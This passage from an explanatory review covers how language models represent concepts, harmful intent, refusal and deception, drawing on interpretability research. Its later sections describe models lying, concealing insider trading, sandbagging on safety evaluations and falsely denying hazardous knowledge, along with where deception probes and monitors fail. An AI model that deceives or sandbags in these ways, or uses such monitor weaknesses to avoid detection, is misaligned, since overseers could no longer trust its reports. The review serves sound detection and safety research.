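If concepts form a hierarchy, the runs may have learned concepts at different levels of it. With two latents available for dogs, one run might learn "dog" and "greyhound" while another learns "hound" and "terrier". Neither dictionary is wrong, but their latents do not match one to one.

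Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different runs may find equally valid tilings of the same curved surface. For example, three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees rebuild a circle perfectly, and so do three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest atoms across the two sets are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

This explanation works only for coarse tilings or surfaces with more dimensions. If each set has four or more atoms evenly spaced on a circle, every atom is within 45 degrees of one in the other set. Their cosine similarity is then at least about 0.71, so all the atoms would count as shared. The region view allows a different ambiguity, because different sets of smaller shapes can add up to the same shape.

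If runs differ because they tile or divide the same space differently, individual atoms should change while the space they span together stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 SAEs for GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that almost never reappeared spanned a similar space each time, but that space had an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, and any two spaces that large would overlap considerably.

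Removing the unstable latents also harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable latents are active less often. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words. These findings are only partly reassuring for the deception alarm, because a latent for a rare kind of deception could easily be among the unstable ones.

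### The case against a correct set

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variation on "dog". Training larger dictionaries would not settle these questions, because a large enough dictionary could have one atom for every example. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character gives each number its own name and so loses the number system.

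Smith also argues that a latent may have no fixed meaning outside the computation that uses it. In one small model, several latents marked whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular task, but their top-activating examples across the whole dataset suggested a narrower meaning.

A system can also behave as if it knew something it does not represent anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many later positions favored it, without any part of the program representing the reason. Similarly, a model might act deceptively without having a feature for deception. Finding such a feature would still be useful, but a list of harmless features would not prove that a model is safe.

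AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, so the example shows what is possible but not what language models do. Smith's argument is strongest against promises of a complete list of features. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to describe a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features exist and try to explain why dictionaries still vary. Under their recovery principle, a dictionary too small to hold every feature will still recover the most common ones if the number of active latents is suitable and the data are varied enough. A larger dictionary should then keep those features and add rarer ones.

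They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They predicted that common latents would persist in larger dictionaries, as about 70% did in the comparison described earlier. They also predicted that dictionaries trained on different texts would share latents. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

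They also predicted that a broad latent lost through feature splitting would return once the dictionary became large enough. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of the words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, its closest equivalent was active on only 24% of them, because narrower latents were active on the others instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure was 95%. The dip disappeared when they allowed more latents to be active in the smaller dictionaries, so the sparsity setting may have caused it.

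Peng and colleagues call the mixtures in smaller dictionaries "molecules". One latent for "transform" combined mathematics, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. On this account, "Einstein" is a molecule too, and a large enough dictionary with enough active latents should separate its parts. Leask and colleagues instead found that latents were more composite in larger dictionaries, but they did not choose the number of active latents as the theory requires.

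Paulo and Belrose took 30% to 42% agreement as evidence against a universal set, while Peng and colleagues took 26% to 59% as evidence for one. How to interpret these figures depends largely on which latents are shared. The theory predicts that the shared latents will be the common ones, and Peng's and Gerasimov's teams both found that tendency.

The theory has large gaps. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, although simulations did much better. The researchers also use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true atoms, which assumes those latents don't split further. They have not yet tested the predictions on the internal layers of a language model.

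Even if the theory is right, it does not always fix the directions. Suppose "bird" is active only when "animal" is. Then

2 × animal + 1 × bird = 3 × animal + 1 × (bird − animal)

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same inputs, but the atom for birds differs between the two sides. The theory therefore determines when each latent should be active, but not which direction an experimenter should use to steer.

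### Starting from a concept named in words

A researcher interested in one concept may not need a complete set of features. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, which works without a dictionary of features. It builds on existing tools that rank single words by how well they fit an activation.

Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it presumably has to represent the concept of a black hole. An existing tool finds "black" in the activation, and Concept Lens has the model complete that word into candidates such as "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the model to keep the concept in mind while reading an unrelated fact about Paris. Concept Lens subtracts the usual average from the activations on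 that fact to get a vector for the candidate, then compares this vector with the original activation.

On 2,400 such sentences in each of five models, the best version ranked the intended concept among the top ten entries 54.5% of the time. The main difficulty was finding the right candidate, since the concept reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases when the researchers supplied it. When they replaced one concept's vector with another's during a run, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

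These vectors are not simply averages of word vectors. When the researchers split words such as "airport" into "air" and "port", Concept Lens recovered the original word at least 98% of the time, while averaging the two pieces recovered it at most 67% of the time. But the method can produce a vector for any phrase, so a vector for "black hole" does not show that the concept is a basic unit of the model. The vector could be a sum of features, a point on a manifold or a typical case in a region.

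### Why good reconstruction cannot decide

A dictionary of straight directions can approximate any shape if it has enough atoms. The seven atoms on the circle, used one at a time, left an average squared error of about 6%. Fourteen would leave 1.7%, and 28 would leave 0.4%. Halving the distance between atoms takes twice as many atoms on a curve, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface and eight times as many on a three-dimensional one. Because adding atoms can always reduce the error, an accurate reconstruction is compatible with all four views.

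*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well at changing the model's output. These common measures are therefore poor guides to whether a dictionary has found the model's features.

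### Observations that could decide

The four views make different predictions about how a dictionary grows, what lies between activations, how steering works and what happens when training is repeated:

| Observation | Sums | Hierarchy | Manifolds | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents needed to rebuild a concept | One for each feature in the sum | One for each level, from general to specific | About as many as the shape's dimensions if the dictionary captures it, and many more if it tiles it | One for each archetype |
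| Straight path between two examples | Stays near real activations if both use the same features | Passes near the shared parent | Leaves the real activations where the shape bends | Stays near them within a region, but may leave them between regions |
| Steering | The effect grows along one direction and other concepts stay the same | The parent's direction favors all its children equally | Following the curve works better than a straight push | The effect peaks near typical cases and then fades |
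| Training again | Common latents return | The same branches return at different levels | Latents change but span the same space | Archetypes return, but their grouping may not |

The number of latents for a concept is informative only if we also know the concept's dimension. Bhalla and colleagues found that extra latents kept helping beyond that dimension, which suggests tiling, where each latent covers a small part of the manifold. A count that levels off early does not rule out a curve, because Michaud and colleagues found that extra latents stopped helping after a few on some artificial manifolds, while thousands could be used on others.

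In DINOv2, straight paths between examples left the real activations, which is consistent with either a curved manifold or several separate regions. Researchers could distinguish the two by looking for real inputs whose activations fill the space between the examples. Such inputs should exist only if the activations form a continuous manifold.

Steering tests can also be hard to interpret. In *Curveball Steering*, straight pushes on highly curved manifolds worked worse the stronger they were. An effect that fades at high strength could mean that the activation has left a curve or passed the center of a region. If a curved path of the same length keeps working, the curve is the better explanation. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the concept, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else.

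Most of these results come from different models and concepts, so we can't combine them to decide whether one set of features is correct. Running all four tests on one concept in one model would be a fairer comparison. Temperature in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good first choice, because its values are easy to vary and researchers have already found a curve for it.

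## How language models represent harm

Developers want to know when a user asks a model for help with something harmful, and several teams have looked for the concept of harm inside language models. Harm is a hard case for all four views because it comes in many kinds and people disagree about where it begins.

### One probe against a few latents

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. A *dense* probe, which can use every number in an activation, might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They expected a probe limited to a few latents to rely on the main components of harm, such as danger or violence, and so to work better *out of distribution*, on data unlike its training data.

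The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing how models respond to such requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers labeled each request by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused. They disguised some harmful requests and turned some harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. This gave them 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different collections and used new disguises and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

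The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent failed to fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples from the same sources, but it did clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The original dictionary had been trained on general text, not chat, so the researchers trained it further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the dense probe. In some cases, the best single latent nearly matched the dense probe.

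They also trained dense probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. Such a probe is a weighted sum of all the latents, so its errors cannot be due to a limit on how many latents it uses. On new data from the same sources, its AUROC was about 0.002 below that of the ordinary dense probe. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the retrained one. The probe with the original dictionary therefore ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about one in 20 pairs, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

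### Is harm a mixture, or did the dictionary miss it?

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short sum for it. What counts as harmful intent may also depend heavily on the judgment of whoever wrote the labels, although Smith and colleagues note that this would make the dense probe's success on new data surprising.

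In the other explanations, the problem lies in the dictionary. It may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, so that a short sum can only approximate them with other latents. It may also have good latents for accidental cues, in which case keeping the sum short does not favor latents for harm over latents for those cues.

The reconstruction results suggest that the dictionary loses relevant information, and the improvement after chat training also suggests that the dictionary is the problem. Neither result rules out a mixture of features, since a better dictionary could supply better features to combine.

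In a discussion of the study, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment does not test how well SAEs decompose activations, since even with a perfect dictionary, a rule that uses few concepts might generalize no better than one that uses many. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that such a large gap implies the SAEs did not find the right concepts. He left open whether the SAEs were poor or harmful intent is not one of the model's true concepts.

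Another commenter suggested that the model might have a single concept close to harmful intent but slightly different from the human label. A latent could then represent the model's concept accurately and still perform worse than a probe trained on the human label. This suggestion and Marks's argument both weaken the case against SAEs as descriptions of the model, but neither makes SAEs more useful for detecting harm as people define it.

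### How probes can learn the wrong thing

The dense probe's score depends on how carefully the data was prepared. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before the main experiment. The dense probe outperformed the SAE in that experiment, but the SAE had helped to clean the data.

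*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained to detect harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the collections used in training. On harmful requests from two other collections, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

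The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes usually classified the requests as harmless. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the form of the requests.

Part of the disagreement with DeepMind may come from the choice of measure. Accuracy depends on where the threshold is, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a badly placed threshold can have low accuracy and a high AUROC. DeepMind's training data also differed because it included harmless requests that contained harmful text. A probe that only recognized alarming words would have made mistakes on these during training.

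### Fifty-five kinds of harm

If harm is a mixture, different kinds of harm might have different directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the attention output of every layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes averaged about 0.90 accuracy on test data.

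To see how many dimensions the 55 probe directions occupy, the researchers found the perpendicular directions that account for most of the probe directions' combined squared length. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of this total. They conclude that harm occupies a nearly one-dimensional space, which would suit an alarm based on one weighted sum.

They then removed each probe's direction w from the activations,

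x′ = x − ((x · w)/(w · w)) w

and trained a second set of probes on what was left. These were still about 0.87 accurate, and a single direction accounted for at least 84% of their combined squared length. Each kind of harm therefore seems to be readable along more than one direction.

The probes did much worse on other data. The researchers combined them by taking the highest of the 55 scores, then tested them on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. The average accuracy was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. This is a poor result, because harmful requests ought to be easy to tell from mathematics problems.

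### Could the experiment itself produce one direction?

Each of the 55 probes was trained on only ten prompts for its own kind of harm, and all of them used the same ten Alpaca prompts as harmless examples. Suppose each probe points from the average harmless activation s to the average activation hₖ for its kind of harm. Its direction is then hₖ − s, so all 55 directions share the term −s, which includes any accidental property of the ten harmless prompts.

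To estimate the effect of sharing a harmless set, suppose the 55 averages and s are all perpendicular to one another and have the same length. Any two of the probe directions still have a cosine of 0.5, and a single direction accounts for about 51% of their combined squared length. A shared harmless set can therefore create a strong common direction among unrelated categories, but in this case it falls well short of 95%, which would require a cosine of about 0.95 between the probes.

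The rest could come from harm or from any other difference between the harmful prompts and Alpaca's. The harmful prompts all came from one collection and may share a style. Probes for fifty-five kinds of cooking question from one source could also be nearly parallel if the questions' style differed enough from Alpaca's.

Some of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that the common direction does not represent harm alone. They ranked the words in a set of other texts by probe score. Nine of the top ten words for weapons at one layer were also in the top ten for data theft at another, and the shared words included "the" and "Halifax". When they grouped the probe directions by similarity, the groups matched the collection's broader categories of harm no better than chance. With so few prompts, the small differences between probes may be mostly noise.

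The accuracy of the second probes is also weak evidence. Each probe had only 20 prompts, so a tenth held out for testing would be either two prompts or individual tokens from prompts the probe had already seen. Many directions can separate so few examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Removing a probe's direction can also leave much of the original signal. If the probe is 30 degrees away from the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, half the length of that difference remains. Removing the direction of the difference itself is a stricter test, because it leaves the two groups with the same average.

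Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, did this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A single direction for harm in general had an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. In the four models used for the removal test, a new direction fitted after removing the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had an average AUROC of only 0.598. Harm in these models looks much closer to a single direction than Shah's second probes suggest.

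However, that direction depends on how one reads the model's activations. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods, one that takes the largest value of each number in the activation across all the tokens of a prompt and one that uses the activation at the last token. At the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart, although each direction also worked well on activations read with the other method. Removing the last-token direction left detection with the first method almost unchanged. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the method, which need not be the feature that the model uses. The two methods are not fully comparable, because taking the largest values from different tokens produces a list of numbers that the model never computed for any one token.

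In a larger experiment, Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 training prompts for each of seven kinds of harm and tracked the direction for each kind through 39 stages in the training of the language model Olmo 3 7B. The directions shared a component but did not merge. Those for violence, financial crime and other nonviolent crime stayed fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations stayed apart.

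Before the model was trained, detectors that compared harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts had a high AUROC, and some of the similarities between kinds of harm were visible. These results must have come from the prompts' wording and form. When the researchers tested the directions on harmful and harmless prompts with the same structure, the untrained model scored near chance, and performance generally rose with training. The model seems to learn something about harm, but the usual comparison with Alpaca exaggerates how much of the shared direction is learned.

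### Refusal: from a line to a cone

Harm is easy to confuse with refusal, because chat models refuse most harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) attributes refusal in each of several chat models to a single direction, found by comparing averages as in the earlier steering example.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on the model's output instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole *cones* of directions that affect refusal. A cone contains every direction of the form

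r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_Nb_N

where the b's are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. With two perpendicular directions, for example, the cone is everything in the quarter of the plane between them. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

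A cone does not by itself prove that there are several features. Suppose refusal depends only on the direction (1, 0). The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular to each other, but both have a component of 0.71 along (1, 0), so pushing along either one increases refusal. Five mutually perpendicular directions could each have a component of about 0.45 along a single feature.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that don't affect one another. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because changing the activations along one in an early layer may change them along the other in a later layer. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction in any layer they check. They found several directions that approximately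 met this condition and still affected refusal. Each additional direction had a weaker effect, but several together had a stronger effect than one alone.

This is good evidence against a single refusal direction, at least in these models. The researchers caution that they used the same target responses to search for all the directions, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They add that shapes other than a cone could also affect refusal. The cone describes which changes to the activations alter the output, and the model's ordinary activations may not fill it.

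### Recognizing harm and refusing are different

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used such mismatches to separate harmfulness from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting added after the instruction.

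The model's internal representations of harmful requests that it accepted were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the whole prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The representation at the end of the instruction therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the one at the end of the prompt mainly whether the model will refuse it.

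Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weak evidence by itself that the model represents the two separately, since Llorente-Saguer found large angles between two directions that both detect harm. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment is more convincing. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no.

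For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the harm direction merely triggered refusals, adding it should not have produced "Certainly". For a harmful request, subtracting the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and adding the refusal direction also produced "No". The refusal direction seems to make words of refusal more likely whatever the request. However, "No" is ambiguous in this test because it can be either a refusal or a judgment that the request is harmless.

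Other evidence also suggests that models represent harm separately from refusal. Llorente-Saguer found that models modified to stop refusing still separated harmful from harmless requests almost exactly as well as the originals. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harm and refusal are only weakly aligned in longer conversations too. Harm directions from different types of conversation had low cosine similarity, but a direction from one type still worked moderately well on another, which suggests that harm occupies a space of several dimensions.

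The summary post for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds that harm directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Shah and colleagues found that steering along the common direction of the 55 probes could raise the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 89% to 100%. This might work because the common direction partly represents refusal, which is more consistent across kinds of harm.

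### Which views fit?

DeepMind's dense probe supports the broad sum view, in which some weighted sum of the activations detects harm. Harm evidently isn't arranged the way lying is in the four-feature model, where no weighted sum works. The experiment counts against the narrower view that a few latents from current dictionaries are enough to detect it. The refusal cone also fits the sum view, because a cone is the Minkowski sum of several rays, each of which could be a separate feature.

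The hierarchy view fits the Olmo results best, since the seven kinds of harm share a component but also differ from one another. The 55 probes add little support for this view, because their common direction could come from the choice of prompts. DeepMind's out-of-distribution test changed the sources and wording of the requests, but testing for a shared parent would require leaving whole kinds of harm out of training.

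These experiments do not settle whether models represent harm as a manifold or a region. They label requests as either harmful or harmless, so they cannot reveal a curve along which harm varies by degree. A dense probe would also work equally well if harmful activations formed a region entirely on one side of its flat boundary. The graded test suggested earlier for deception would help here too. It could use requests in the same style that range from how a lock works, to opening one's own door without a key, to entering a neighbor's house.

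## How language models represent deception

Deception is harder for a probe to detect than a harmful request, which can be identified from what the user wants alone. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on how it relates to what the model represents as true, and perhaps on whether the model is trying to make someone believe the answer. Researchers disagree about which of these matters, so they also disagree about which answers to label as deceptive.

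### What counts as deception

People use the word "deception" for several kinds of behavior. A model can state something false, although a model that repeats a common myth isn't deceiving anyone. It can mislead with true statements by leaving out the one that matters, like a trader who reports everything except an illegal tip. It can also play a character who lies, conceal a secret or a broken rule, or do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

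In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they cannot tell how well a detector would catch it.

One difficulty is that deceptive behavior can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead whenever it feels threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. If its owner looks sceptical, a dog that tracks its owner's beliefs should give up, while one that has merely learned that whining opens doors should carry on. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. The same may be true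 of the sleeper agents that a linear probe detected so well.

Role-play is also hard to label. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often answered "an AI safety researcher". So Gemini may have been writing fiction without trying to fool anyone.

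A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its answers count as lies only if it still believed it was Gemini. In contrast, models playing the characters from MASK almost always dropped them when simply asked to stop role-playing.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. Examples are easier to produce than examples of intentional deception, but they are also hard to label because the model may be role-playing or its beliefs may have changed. This approach also misses deception by omission.

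*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that a single lie may be a chance result of sampling, not the model's most probable answer. A model computes a score for each possible next token, and the software often picks one at random according to those scores. Researchers can also make mistakes by interpreting an earlier decision in light of a later answer, by assuming that a model prefers a false answer because deception is useful, or by treating deceptive behavior as a strategy the model developed by itself.

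These disputes also affect how researchers interpret the geometry. If a dataset mixes reflexes, role-play and real attempts to mislead, the several directions a researcher finds for "deception" may represent different behaviors that share only that label.

### Truth: from a line to a plane

Many researchers studying deception started with truth, its simplest component. Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared a model's activations on true and false statements. The difference between the two averages worked as a probe for truth, even on some subjects that were not in the probe's training data. This suggested that the model represented truth along a single direction.

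However, Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that earlier truth probes, trained by Azaria and Mitchell, could fail on negated versions of their training statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained such failures with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction tracks truth in every statement, and the other depends on polarity, which is whether the statement is affirmative or negated. This example uses invented numbers:

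| Statement | Activation | Score from a probe along (1, 2) | Score from a probe along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It separates the true affirmative statement from the false one, but gives the false negated statement a higher score than the true one. When the training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinate averages out and the probe points along (1, 0), which separates true from false for all four statements.

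In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, using statements that are true by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, a form of sycophancy, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count the true ones as lies.

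On the pretending dataset, a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank the cases backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked honesty as the researchers define it would have an AUROC near 1. An AUROC near 0.5 matches neither kind of probe.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so Llama cannot have only one feature for literal truth and one for the instruction to pretend. No weighted sum of those two could favor true statements in one dataset and false ones in another, just as no weighted sum could detect lying in the four-feature model. Llama must either represent something more, such as whether a statement matches what the user expects, or store truth along different directions in different settings.

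Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist. In one test, they removed everything a linear probe could use to read one of five kinds of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, which would have been impossible if all five relied on a single direction. The new probes also transferred to some of the other kinds, but not all.

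The cosine between two probes predicted only moderately well whether one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it predicted this almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). This is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and if one probe separates that data almost perfectly, any probe with closely matching scores will too. Still, two probes with a low cosine can classify examples in nearly the same way when they differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

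Training can also change the geometry. Truth probes for Llama-70B had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it.

### Probes trained on deceptive answers

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two datasets, one pairing instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other containing answers to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

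The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Because the settings differ so much, this is good evidence for a shared component, although the researchers consider the performance insufficient for a robust defence. The settings may partly share role-play, since the insider-trading scenario has the model act as a trading bot.

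Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied the paired instructions more closely in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave the model the start of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut the text off before the statement became true or false, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction.

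On ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. On one part of MASK it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank lies below honest answers. Probes trained on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. They wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and using the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because they picked each winner by its score on the test data, and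 the best of many noisy scores tends to be high. Some of the winners still make sense, such as the probe with instructions about lying under pressure, which scored 0.697 on the part of MASK where the standard probe scored 0.374.

Probes trained on some kinds of deception can also give reversed results on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on models that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. On Mistral Small, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14, depending on the layer, which means it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than false denials. The probe may have been detecting misconduct in general, since a false denial resembles a careful refusal, while an honest "yes" sounds like an offer to help with something dangerous.

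A probe with a high AUROC may still miss many cases at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified information. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when at most 1% could be flagged. It read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts of another, Gemini. The result therefore shows that GLM represents signs of deception in text, but not what happens inside Gemini when it deceives.

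### The part that transfers

A probe that works on one kind of deception often fails on another. To find out why, Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a role-play probe that carries over to other kinds of deception. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the probe on 59 honest and 172 deceptive role-play answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that might conceal insider trading, 0.874 when the model had to confirm its earlier denial, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

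The researchers then kept the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most. Probes trained on each target setting using these components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe had weighted them badly for the new settings.

Next, the researchers built a small set of components for each target setting. At each step, they added the component that most improved the role-play probe's score on labelled examples from that setting, stopping when no addition raised the score by more than 0.001. The sets averaged 15, 8 and 14 components. The target data determined which components the probe could use, but their weights always came from role-play.

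| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all information | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Because the weights came from role-play, the chosen components must separate honest and deceptive answers in roughly the same way in both settings. The rest contain cues that help in role-play but mislead elsewhere. This suggests that there is a small shared subspace alongside many cues specific to each setting. For example, suppose the role-play probe adds 1 for an evasive answer and 2 for an answer that begins with "No", because most role-play lies begin that way. In a new setting where the honest answers begin with "No" and the lies do not, an evasive lie scores 1 and an honest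 answer scores 2. Without the "No" cue, the scores are 1 and 0, so the lie correctly scores higher.

Choosing components with target labels gives an upper bound, because a developer would not have labels for an unfamiliar kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from the role-play examples at its two extremes and rate how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. In two separate runs, the language model gave 19 components a 6 out of 10, the highest rating it gave any component. A probe limited to these 19 closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. The third setting, where the model confirms its denial, had too little room for improvement to be informative. A probe trained on the other 81 components did worse in all three settings than the one trained on the 19.

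One of the 19 separates denying or deflecting from giving specific details, and another tracks hedged, defensive wording. Both reflect how deceptive answers tend to sound, and they don't have to involve comparing what the model says with what it believes.

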